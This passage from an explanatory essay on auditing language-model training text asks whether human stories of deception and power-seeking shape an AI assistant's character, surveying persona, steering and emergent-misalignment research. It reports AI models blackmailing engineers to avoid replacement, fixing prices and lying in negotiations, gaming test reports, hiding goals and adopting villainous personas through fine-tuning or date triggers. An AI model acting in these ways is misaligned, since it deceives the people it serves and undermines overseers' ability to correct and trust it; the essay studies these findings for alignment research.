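# Should audits of AI training text count human deception and power-seeking?

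## What does an audit of training text count, and what is the dispute about human text?

A corpus audit sorts the documents in a language model's training text into defined categories and estimates how common each one is. Researchers have run audits to look for toxic language, private information and leaked questions from the tests used to grade models. More recently, some have looked for AI-specific text, meaning text that describes the behavior of real or fictional AI systems. They worry that a model trained on many accounts of AI systems lying to their makers might learn to lie too. But novels, histories and business books also contain many accounts of people deceiving, manipulating and betraying each other or grabbing power. Text of this kind that a model might use as a pattern for its own conduct can be called human template text, and it is not obvious whether an audit should count it.

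### How text becomes an assistant

A language model's training starts with pretraining. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a document from the text before it, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely next time. The text used for this stage, called the pretraining corpus, is far too large for anyone to read. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured ten such corpora in *What's In My Big Data?*. C4, one of the better known, has about 365 million documents and 154 billion tokens, and the largest has 2.7 trillion tokens.

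Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. It will therefore answer a question only if an answer is the likely continuation.

Many developers then add midtraining, a short late stage on selected or specially written text. For example, in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their models on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, with some multiple-choice questions mixed in. Researchers can also add synthetic documents at this stage, machine-written texts in the style of ordinary web or book pages. An auditor who samples only the pretraining corpus will miss the midtraining text, though the model learns from it in the same way.

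Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues with users, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and making harmful ones less likely.

The dialogues need a character who replies. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example of how a base model comes to simulate characters. They gave one the opening of a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. In the model's continuation, David has wanted the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference that spoils her chances. To write that, the model has to keep track of what each character wants and what Linda doesn't know. A persona is a character of this kind, with traits and aims that a model can simulate.

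The Assistant is the persona that a chat model plays when it answers users. Developers lay out the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines. This works to some extent even before post-training. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021 researchers got a rudimentary assistant out of a base model by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a version for lay readers, describes the user as talking to a character in an AI-generated story. The persona selection model is one answer to the question of how far that picture still holds after post-training.

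### How an audit works

Elazar and colleagues complain that developers who release a corpus usually explain how they built it but not what it contains. The companies behind the best-known models often disclose neither. An audit provides some of the missing information, in roughly five steps.

The auditor begins with a taxonomy, a written list of categories with rules for borderline cases. For example, the auditor has to decide whether a court report about a fraudster or a manual on spotting fraud counts as text about deception. Two auditors who decide differently will get different numbers from the same corpus without either being wrong.

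The auditor then takes a sample of the text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), an audit of harmful content, drew 3 million web pages from Common Crawl, a huge open archive of the web, and from the filtered collections C4 and FineWeb. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. (Pew was looking for text written by AI, not text about AI, but the sampling problem is the same.) Sampling isn't always necessary. Elazar and colleagues built tools that can count and search across more than 35 terabytes of text, which is ideal for anything a search string can pick out, but no search string can pick out betrayal.

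Someone then has to label the sample. People can label a few thousand documents by hand, but larger samples need a classifier, often another language model with the taxonomy in its instructions. Classifiers make mistakes, and Pew Research Center warns that the kind of detector it uses sometimes misclassifies individual documents, producing both false positives and false negatives.

How much this matters depends on how rare the category is. Suppose a share *p* of documents truly belongs to the category, the classifier catches a share *s* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of all the others. The share it flags is then

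*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose a hypothetical classifier catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, it will flag about 1.1% of the sample, and roughly eleven in twelve of those flags will be wrong. If the true prevalence is 20%, it will flag 18.8%, and about 96% of those flags will be right. An auditor who has measured the catch rate *s* and the false-flag rate *f* on hand-labelled documents can calculate the true prevalence *p* from the flagged share *q*, using *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). But when the category is rare, a small error in *f* causes a large relative error in *p*.

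The fourth step is to estimate prevalence. *Towards Safer Pretraining* puts toxic content at 4.1% of its Common Crawl pages, compared with 2.11% for C4 and 3.9% for FineWeb. Sexual content makes up more than half of the toxic content in the Common Crawl pages. These are shares of pages, and using a different unit can change the estimate considerably. In a corpus called The Pile, Elazar and colleagues found one encyclopedia of 28 million tokens and 7,533 documents containing only blank space. Counting by documents gives the encyclopedia the same weight as a single blank document, while counting by tokens gives the blank documents almost no weight. Similarly, a long novel with a single betrayal could be counted as one document, several hundred thousand tokens, or a couple of passages. Duplicates also affect the estimate, because a category's share of the text a model is trained on may differ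 from its share of distinct texts. About half the documents in RedPajama, another corpus in the study, are copies.

An audit for toxic language could reasonably stop at the count, because a developer may want to remove that material whatever it does to the model. Nobody proposes to remove *Othello* on principle, so a count of text about deception matters only if it is related to how the model behaves, and the last step is to compare the count with that behavior. One way is to look for a correlation. Elazar and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reasoned better with terms that were more frequent in their training text. Such correlations can mislead, since corpora that differ in one respect usually differ in many. The better way is to change the corpus, retrain the model and see how its behavior changes, as Tice and colleagues did for text about AI. Retraining is expensive, so an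 auditor needs some idea in advance of which text to change.

### Why audits began with text about AI

The idea of auditing training text came from a worry that Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, named "self-fulfilling misalignment" in March 2025. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, which he posted under his screen name (TurnTrout, 2025), argues that a model which learns to predict blog posts about powerful AI systems with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. An AI system is "misaligned" if it works against the intentions of the people it is supposed to serve. Turner first asked other researchers for a dataset with which to measure existing models. If the results were positive, he wanted small-scale tests of remedies, and then a large trial at an AI company.

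A 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe had already given some reason to think a description alone could do this. Researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of it doing so. If statements about an AI can lead a model to respond in a particular language, science fiction might lead it to behave in worse ways.

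In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, a later article for general readers, Turner still called the idea "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was likely real. He had noticed that the misbehaviour researchers find in models looks suspiciously like the misbehaviour people had predicted online. The predictions may have caused the misbehaviour, but they may also have been accurate, or researchers may be finding what they look for.

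Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since gone further. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail engineers who were going to replace it, and Euronews (2026) quotes the company as tracing this to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The research behind the statement is more cautious. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, argue that safety training at the time consisted mostly of chat, so when a test had the model act on its own with software tools, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining. As some evidence for this, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model's expectations about how an AI behaves "most likely" came from science fiction. They also found that training on new stories about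 well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour. This is good evidence that stories about AI can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show which text caused the misbehaviour. The model could also have learned blackmail from stories about people, such as thrillers.

Another reason to start with AI is that text about it is comparatively easy to find. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist of terms for AI in general and for intelligent non-human characters shown in a bad light, which flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data. Most of the flagged text need not involve an AI doing anything wrong. A blocklist can include a name like HAL 9000, but David's lukewarm reference contains no such term to search for.

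### The computer and the manager

Here are two passages, both invented. The first borrows from HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

> The ship's computer had learned that the crew meant to switch it off. It told them the antenna had failed, and waited for one of them to go outside.

> The regional manager had learned that Ines was in line for the post he wanted. He told the board she had missed her targets, and waited for her name to come off the list.

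An audit of AI-specific text counts the first passage and ignores the second. A critic of this approach would point out that the passages differ little. In each, an agent lies to get past someone who stands in the way of what it wants, and a model needs the same understanding of motive to predict how either passage ends. Marks and colleagues predict that when the Assistant deceives, the model's internal representation of this will be much like its representation of deceptive people in the pretraining corpus. If so, an audit that counts only text about AI omits most of the text that teaches the model about deception.

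The objection to counting human deception and power-seeking is that text about them is so common. AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, makes a similar point in *Against misalignment as self fulfilling*, which answers critics who fear that such forecasts will make AI systems worse. The group calls its own writing a drop in the ocean because there are already thousands of stories about good AIs and thousands about bad ones, "not to mention the millions of stories about good or bad people". These figures are rhetorical, and the group was discussing the effect of one more story rather than audits, but the same reasoning applies. If every large corpus is full of human deception and power-seeking, an auditor learns little from a high count of them, and adding that count to the count of AI villains will obscure the number the auditor wanted.

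This reply is compatible with human text having an effect. A sceptic about counting could believe that the model learned everything it knows about lying from text about office treachery. The two sides can talk past each other for a long time because "does human text matter?" combines at least three questions.

### Ability, inclination and the usefulness of the count

Human text very likely contributes to a model's *ability* to deceive, and little of the dispute about audits is over this point. A base model that could not follow David's reasoning would be poor at predicting fiction, court records and most political history. Few developers would want a model without that understanding, because a model must recognise a con to help the person being conned.

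Whether human text makes a model more *inclined* to deceive is a separate question from whether it makes the model better able to. A model might know all about deception while the Assistant persona it plays never deceives anyone. To test ability, researchers tell the model to deceive and measure how well it does. To test inclination, they give it situations in which deception would be to its advantage, leave the choice open, and record the misalignment rate, which is the share of those situations in which it picks the deceptive, harmful or power-seeking option. Tice and colleagues call pretraining's contribution to inclination the "alignment prior", meaning the mix of aligned and misaligned conduct to expect from a base model when a researcher gives it a certain persona to play. Turner's worry was about inclination from the start, so the argument that a clever model would work out the concept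 of lying anyway does not answer it.

Pretraining text of any kind may also not determine a model's inclinations. AI Futures Project thinks post-training matters much more, and notes that Claude seems to share its maker's interest in animal rights, which is not the prevailing view on the internet. It also expects that training on hard problems, with rewards for success, will make models inclined to seek power whatever their pretraining text contains. If that is right, the examples of the manager and the ship's computer both matter less.

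Even if human text affects a model's inclinations, counting it may not help anyone predict or change what the model does. Fires need oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why one warehouse burned and the one next door didn't, because both had the same amount. Similarly, if human template text makes up about the same share of every corpus, its prevalence can't explain why one model deceives more often than another, however much deception all of them learned from it. And if a developer can't remove that text without badly damaging the corpus, a total alone gives little guidance on what to do.

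The oxygen comparison can fail, though. Corpora may differ more than people assume, for instance in how much fiction they contain. Some kinds of human text may also vary a great deal while the total stays the same, such as stories in which the liar prospers and stories in which he is caught. A count might even be useful if the counted text has no causal effect, as long as it tracks some other feature of the corpus that does change behaviour, but filtering out the counted text would then not have the effect a developer wanted.

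## Why would an AI assistant take human behaviour as its model?

The case for counting human deception and power-seeking depends on where an AI assistant's character comes from. If a model builds the Assistant from characters in its pretraining text, and most of those characters are human, then text about people who lie might affect whether the Assistant lies.

1. To predict text about people, a language model has to represent what they believe and want.
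2. Post-training builds the Assistant out of characters that the model has already learned to represent, most of them human.
3. When the Assistant meets a situation that its post-training didn't cover, it does what those characters would do.
4. The characters it draws on at that point include people who deceive and seek power.

If all of this is true, human template text affects the Assistant's inclinations as well as its abilities. There is much better evidence for claims about what a model represents than for claims about what the Assistant then does.

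### Learning characters from text

Andreas (2022) made an early version of the argument in *Language Models as Agent Models*. People write documents to achieve something in the world, but a language model gets only the documents and has no direct evidence of what the writers were thinking. Andreas argued that a model can still learn about the writers' goals, though critics had often concluded otherwise. To predict the next word, it can infer what sort of agent probably wrote the text so far, and then predict what such an agent would write next. A shopper who notices the seller's phone number in a product review makes a similar inference about who wrote it. Andreas defended the claim only in a narrow sense, but the findings he surveyed suggested that even the error-prone models of 2022 could represent an author's beliefs and goals.

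Marks and colleagues do not claim that the persona selection model is original. Besides Andreas, they credit a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus and a 2023 paper by Shanahan and colleagues, among others. Their own version emphasizes post-training. They think it refines the model's representation of the Assistant, a character whose traits, beliefs and aims then largely determine how the finished system behaves.

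The story about Linda and David has an implied author as well as two characters, and the author may well disapprove of David. Similarly, a lot of text about deception comes from writers who aren't deceiving anyone, such as a journalist exposing a fraud. If a model learns how to behave from the people who write its training text, the journalist's article is an example of honesty. It is an example of deception only if the model learns from the people the text is about. Andreas's argument alone doesn't establish whether the Assistant will take after the writers or the people they describe.

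### What a feature is and what steering shows

Some of the evidence about the Assistant comes from inside the models, and it needs a little vocabulary. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *feature* is a direction in the space of possible activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. To find features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each list of activations **x** as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

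**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Here **b** is a constant, each **d** is the direction of one feature, and each *f* measures how active that feature is on this piece of text. The training penalises activity, so nearly all the *f*s are zero at any moment. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest version had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token. The sums accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so the features may miss up to about a third of it.

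Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the text that activates it most strongly. To find out whether it also affects behaviour, they *steer* with it, which means adding a multiple *α* of its direction to the activations while the model writes:

**x**′ = **x** + *α***d**

If a positive *α* makes the model do something more and a negative *α* makes it do it less, the direction plays some part in causing the behaviour. *i am the golden gate bridge*, a commentary on the Claude 3 Sonnet work, describes a feature that is active when the model reads a scam email. Turning it up can get the model to write scam emails. Marks and colleagues mention similar results for secrecy, sycophancy (flattering the user) and sarcasm. Each of these features is active on pretraining text in which people show the trait, and steering with it makes the Assistant show the trait too.

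Steering shows what a model would do if a feature were more active than usual, but not that the feature ever becomes that active in ordinary use. Claude 3 Sonnet had features for lying, deception and power-seeking, but Templeton and colleagues warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. So a representation shared between human liars and the Assistant is evidence that the Assistant can lie, but not that it is inclined to.

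### Is the Assistant made of people?

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly doesn't build an Assistant from scratch, with internal representations unlike those of any character in the corpus. They base this on two lines of research.

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) studied *persona vectors*, which are directions in activation space for character traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. Researchers can compute a vector automatically from a written description of the trait. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the vector is the difference between the model's average activations on responses with the trait and on responses without it. According to Marks and colleagues, the "evil" vector breaks down into features for concepts such as psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, and these features are active on pretraining text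 that illustrates them. The same vectors are involved whether someone changes the model's character with a prompt or with further training. This suggests that further training selects among characters the model already has.

The other is a map of the characters themselves. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, told three openly available models to play 275 roles, from consultant to leviathan, and asked each role the same 240 questions, including how it views people who take credit for others' work. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from characters like bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the model's ordinary Assistant was very close to the consultants' end. They defined the "Assistant Axis" as the average for the ordinary Assistant minus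 the average for all the roles.

Lu and colleagues tested whether post-training had created this axis by steering two base models with it and having them complete sentences beginning "My job is to". Steering made the completions describe therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals more often, and religious callings less often. Lu and colleagues infer that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters that exist before post-training, and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, later.

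This is good evidence that the Assistant is built from human characters, but those characters are consultants and therapists rather than the ones an auditor of deception would count. Narcissists and zealots are among the roles least like the Assistant in two of the three models. Anyone who accepts this result could reasonably say that the most important human text is text about people being helpful.

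Marks and colleagues also warn that the evidence may be lopsided. Representations that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those a model forms during post-training, in which case researchers would mostly find the ones from pretraining. Some representations do appear only after post-training. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, these made up less than 1% of the total, but they often concerned behaviours such as refusing requests. Refusal is a large part of what makes a safe assistant different from a base model, so the percentage may understate their importance.

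### What happens in unfamiliar situations

The argument for counting human text depends on the model falling back on characters it learned before post-training when the Assistant faces situations outside the limited range that post-training covers. Marks and colleagues discuss one theory of why it would, which treats training as weighing evidence. The base model has, in effect, a range of hypotheses about who is speaking. Each training example makes the hypotheses that predicted it more likely and the others less likely.

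They don't work through the arithmetic, but it shows when pretraining text would matter. Take just two hypotheses: the Assistant is honest (*H*), or it is a schemer who lies only when lying pays (*S*). By Bayes' rule, the odds after post-training are

P(*S* | replies) / P(*H* | replies) = [P(*S*) / P(*H*)] × [P(replies | *S*) / P(replies | *H*)].

The odds P(*S*)/P(*H*) come from pretraining, and post-training supplies the other ratio. If extra text about schemers doubles the pretraining odds, one training reply that an honest speaker is twice as likely as a schemer to give cancels the change, and ten such replies reduce the odds by a factor of 1,024. At that rate, the amount of bad text in the corpus hardly matters. But a competent schemer gives the same replies as an honest assistant as long as it has nothing to gain by lying. These replies are equally likely under both hypotheses, so even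 a million of them would not change the odds set by pretraining. On this theory, pretraining has the most influence over conduct that post-training fails to test.

The theory gives less support to counting than it might seem to. P(*S*)/P(*H*) is the odds that *this* speaker, who is politely answering a question about a spreadsheet, is a schemer, not the ratio of schemers to honest people in the corpus. Most villains in novels don't appear in that kind of conversation, so a hundred Jacobean tragedies might barely change those odds, and might change them less than one memoir by a crooked financial adviser.

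Marks and colleagues also think the strict form of the theory is too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless task (heads) and a plan to poison a city's water (tails). The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, its base model was typically close to even between the two. The coin is in the user's part of the text and how it lands doesn't depend on anyone's character, so post-training had changed more than the model's idea of what the Assistant would say.

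Lu and colleagues found more direct evidence that models move away from the Assistant's usual character under some conditions. They simulated long conversations and tracked the models' activations along their axis. The models stayed near the Assistant's end when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody had asked them to play a part. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models a role and then made a harmful request. The further the role had moved a model from the Assistant, the more often it complied, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

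The particular role also mattered, since *demon* led to more harmful answers than *angel* even though both were about equally far from the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues limited how far the activations could move along the axis, they cut harmful responses to prompts that assign a dangerous role by nearly 60%, without making the models less capable.

So when a model leaves the Assistant's usual character, its behaviour depends partly on which other character it takes on. That supports the general idea that models fall back on characters from pretraining. But the researchers chose the demon, so the result doesn't show that an Assistant about to be replaced by a newer system would take on the character of a demon, or of an office schemer like David, without being told to.

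### Where the villains come in

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI have come closer to connecting nasty human characters with a misbehaving assistant. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as wrong advice about car repairs, makes it malicious in general. They looked for the features behind this effect in four stages.

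They first trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from some of GPT-4o's pretraining data. Then they ran the model on 44 test prompts, before and after the bad training, and ranked the features by how much their activation increased. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most malicious answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. Finally, they read the text that activated those ten.

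The strongest of these features, named "toxic persona", makes ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers when researchers turn it up. Turning it down in the badly trained models suppresses their malicious answers, more completely in some models than in others. In pretraining text, the feature responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the work, prints three examples. In one, two German airmen in 1941 laugh about firing on a crowd. In another, a girl in Harry Potter fan fiction plots to trap Harry into marriage. In the third, a man boasts of his system for seducing women. All three passages are about people, so an audit of only AI-specific text would have ignored them.

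This is probably the best single result from inside a model for the argument about human text, but it leaves a lot open. A passage that activates a feature may not have helped create it, and the researchers took these passages from an open collection rather than from the autoencoder's training data. Six of the ten features also have some connection with sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice and one for scathing reviews. If those features matter, some of the relevant text shows no deception or power-seeking, and a count of human template text would miss it. The villainous character came from the corpus, but the Assistant started behaving like it only after training on bad advice, which also made the feature more active.

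In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the text behind features of this sort. In four openly available models, they found 25 features that cause misalignment when turned up, including one in Qwen 2.5 7B that they call "Machiavellian Strategist". For 23 of them, they searched a million web documents for those that activated the feature most. Recurring subjects included fictional villains, coercive control and people who justify harm as self-defence. Many of the documents were blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about characters.

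They then picked three features and trained models on the documents to see whether the text would make the models misbehave. It mostly didn't. After they had tidied the documents and paired them with suitable prompts, the highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a version of Gemma 3 27B that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Misalignment rose when they had a language model write new prompts and replies based on the same documents. Gemma 3 trained on these gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time, and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent. When the prompts and replies were based on random documents, the misalignment rate was only 3.96%.

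The subject matter evidently has some effect, but only when the model can take the text as the Assistant's own words. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the training may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. Machine-written text may instead be effective because of some other property. In either case, human text about villains had little effect when used as late training for a finished chat model. This is weaker evidence about pretraining, where such text is far more plentiful and the model is still learning what a person is. Vetter and colleagues say the direct test would be to add or remove the documents during pretraining, which was beyond their budget.

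### The Assistant knows that it is an AI

The persona selection model also provides an argument for the other side of the dispute. One of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant will therefore draw on the AI characters in the corpus, many of whom are bad role models. In one test, they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible is a common example in writing about AI takeover. Anthropic doesn't reward Claude for wanting to make paperclips, and people who deceive others don't usually have that goal, so the idea almost certainly came from text about AI.

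But AI assistants also borrow from people in ways that no robot story would suggest. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These are errors, since the Assistant knows it's an AI, and they suggest that this knowledge doesn't stop it from imitating human characters.

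The source an assistant draws on may depend on the situation. Few human characters have faced anything quite like the choice of whether to accept being shut down, so stories about AI are the obvious precedent there, while people are the obvious precedent for a price negotiation. If so, auditing AI-specific text would reveal most about how a model reacts to its makers, and auditing human text would reveal more about how it handles the ordinary work they give it. This is a conjecture, and none of the interpretability results above tests it.

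### Deception with no character to copy

All of this assumes that when the Assistant deceives, it does so as a character would. Marks and colleagues are unsure how far that is true. One extreme view is that the model itself has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. The other is that the model is a neutral simulator, and all the goals belong to the characters it simulates. Between the two, they describe a model that has learned only a simple rule for switching characters, which could still lead it to deceive people. In their example, the model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate Alice pretending not to know, in which case the character is lying. Or it might simulate Alice until someone mentions the Olympics and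 then switch to Bob, who really doesn't know. The user gets a false impression either way, but in the second case no character has lied.

Rewards can also produce deception. *AI Deception*, a survey by Boyuan Chen, Sitong Fang and colleagues (2025), lists imitation of training data as one source of a model's incentive to deceive, along with two others. One is a badly specified reward, which reinforces something other than what the developers want. If a grader only checks whether a coding model reports that its tests passed, the model can earn the reward by saying they did, even if they failed. The other is that a model may learn a goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behaviour elsewhere. The survey counts behaviour as deceptive if it gives someone a false belief that benefits the system, whatever the system intended, so a model could learn to deceive by trial and error without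 any examples of lying to imitate.

Some experiments support this. Wang and colleagues report that models which learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, although they scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. But the toxic persona feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat. Reward may therefore teach the model to cheat, and what the model has learned about the sort of person who cheats may then influence its other behaviour. An auditor who found a lot of human template text in the corpus would have found at most one of the two causes.

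Deception is also useful for many purposes. *AI Deception* argues that hiding one's objectives or abilities can earn a higher reward under many training regimes. An agent can pursue its own goals without examples of people pursuing theirs. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from human games. They expect that much longer post-training could give models more room to develop goals of their own, though they hadn't noticed their account getting worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

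The explanations can be hard to tell apart in practice. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. The corpus describes many businesspeople who did the same, so the model may have imitated them. But fixing prices also raises profits, so a system trained on no text about cartels could still discover the tactic.

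## Do experiments show human characters and stories changing what a model does?

Researchers often can't tell from an assistant's behaviour alone where it learned a tactic. They have two better ways to look for the influence of human text. They can fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples, and see what sort of character it turns into. They can also estimate which training documents made a model more likely to write a particular response.

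### Insecure code

Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident in 2025. They were studying whether models can describe traits they haven't been told they have, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*. They had fine-tuned a model to prefer risky bets, and it described its decisions as "bold", although the training data didn't contain words like "risk". Next they collected 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an unlabeled security flaw. GPT-4o learned to write insecure code from these, as expected. When asked to rate itself out of 100, it gave its code 15 for security and itself 40 for alignment.

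The second score made them wonder what else had changed. The model refused to give them a recipe for napalm, but in response to innocent questions it suggested that someone who had had enough of her husband should bake him muffins laced with antifreeze, and said that AIs should enslave humans. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Researchers at Imperial College London later reached 40% by training models on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports.

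To test whether further training simply wears away a model's safety training, Betley's group compared the models trained on insecure code with models that had been fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests. The latter gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, cite earlier findings that harmless versions of the same datasets don't produce comparable misalignment, and that the insecure code doesn't either if the training data explains that it is for teaching.

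The finding about teaching is the most relevant to human characters. The code is just as insecure in both cases, so the difference presumably comes from what the model infers about whoever would write it. Someone who adds a security hole to a stranger's program without telling them is probably malicious, while a lecturer who does it on request isn't. Another of the group's experiments suggests something similar. They fine-tuned models on "evil" numbers such as 666, 911 and 1488 (a neo-Nazi code), and one of these models recommended scamming, stealing and lying as ways to make quick money. Those numbers are sinister only because of what people have written about them, so the model must have learned the association in pretraining.

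It is harder to tell which villains the models were imitating. The antifreeze muffins come from a long tradition of domestic poisoning, and the enslavement of humanity comes from science fiction. But the model gave the second answer after a user asked for its philosophical thoughts, mostly about humans and AIs, in a question that Paulo and colleagues reprint. Because the user had already brought up AI, the answer is weak evidence of which villains the model would imitate otherwise.

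Most of these answers also aren't deceptive, since a model hiding its aims wouldn't tell a researcher that it wants to enslave people. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested deception more directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They fine-tuned an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice, and compared it with versions trained on correct answers. One of their tests, MASK, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. In the part about providing facts, wrong mathematics reduced the honesty score from 56.9 to 34.3, and wrong medical advice reduced it from 55.1 to 38.0. In a part about disinformation, insecure code reduced the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but wrong mathematics raised it.

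Results were more mixed on a second test, which looks for final answers that contradict the model's own reasoning. Fine-tuning on severely wrong medical advice produced a deception rate of 34.46%, against 22.16% for correct advice. Fine-tuning on severely insecure code produced a rate of 26.79%, almost the same as the model's rate before any fine-tuning (26.94%). The MASK results may also have a simpler explanation, since a model trained to give false answers might give more of them without taking on any character.

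*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises a different doubt. Fine-tuning could damage a model's ability to play distinct characters, rather than turn the Assistant into a darker character and leave the others intact. To look for such damage, the researchers asked models from four families, including GPT-4o, to answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing a range of personas. They compared the original models with versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on secure code. After training on insecure code, a model playing the same persona answered the same question less consistently. Some misaligned answers may come from this damage rather than from a darker character. But both changes could happen together, and damage alone would not easily explain why turning down OpenAI's toxic persona feature suppresses malicious answers.

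### Bird names, Hitler and the Terminator

The insecure-code experiment produced an unnamed villain. Betley and others later produced well-known characters in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. The paper's abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026).

Researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as one giving Wagner as the speaker's favourite music. Each fact was harmless, and none was enough on its own to identify him. The model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. The fine-tuning data contained no hatred or politics, so the model must have learned the rest of the character in pretraining.

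In another experiment, researchers trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The character it adopted was harmless and was not a particular person. This suggests that emergent misalignment is one case of a more general effect, in which a model generalises from a few examples to the kind of speaker who would produce them.

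The third experiment used the Terminator films. The researchers trained a model on benevolent goals, like those of the good Terminator in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film. The model had evidently learned from pretraining that the character behaves differently in the two films. Since the Terminator is a machine, an audit of AI-specific text would count stories about it. The Hitler result shows that a model can adopt a human's character in much the same way.

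The Hitler experiment is also evidence about whether the Assistant takes after a text's authors or the people they write about. Nearly everyone who writes about Hitler condemns him, but the model took on his character and not a historian's. It may have learned that character partly from his speeches and book, which are widely available, and the 90 answers put the model in his position because they were about "its" tastes. Still, disapproving text does seem able to supply a character for a model to imitate, at least when someone pushes it to. An auditor who left out history and journalism because their authors are honest could miss material that a model can use.

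None of this shows that the *number* of texts about such people matters, because the researchers changed only the fine-tuning data and not the pretraining corpus. If training works like weighing evidence, the number might hardly matter in an experiment like this one. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 90 facts is only 1.5 times as likely to be true of Hitler as of a random person. If the facts are independent, they multiply the odds that the speaker is Hitler by 1.5⁹⁰, or about 7 quadrillion, which would far outweigh even a thousandfold cut in the starting odds.

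The model needs some minimum amount of text about Hitler to know who he was. Any corpus worth training on would contain far more than the minimum about liars and office schemers. But this kind of fine-tuning is a poor test of whether the amount of text matters, because the researchers deliberately supply overwhelming evidence for one character.

### How an influence function works

Fine-tuning shows which characters a model can play, but not which documents it learned them from. An influence function is a calculation that traces a piece of output back to the training documents. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to check whether particular data points had an outsized effect on their results. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters (a model's adjustable internal numbers).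 The largest model anyone had tried it on before was an image model with 300 million.

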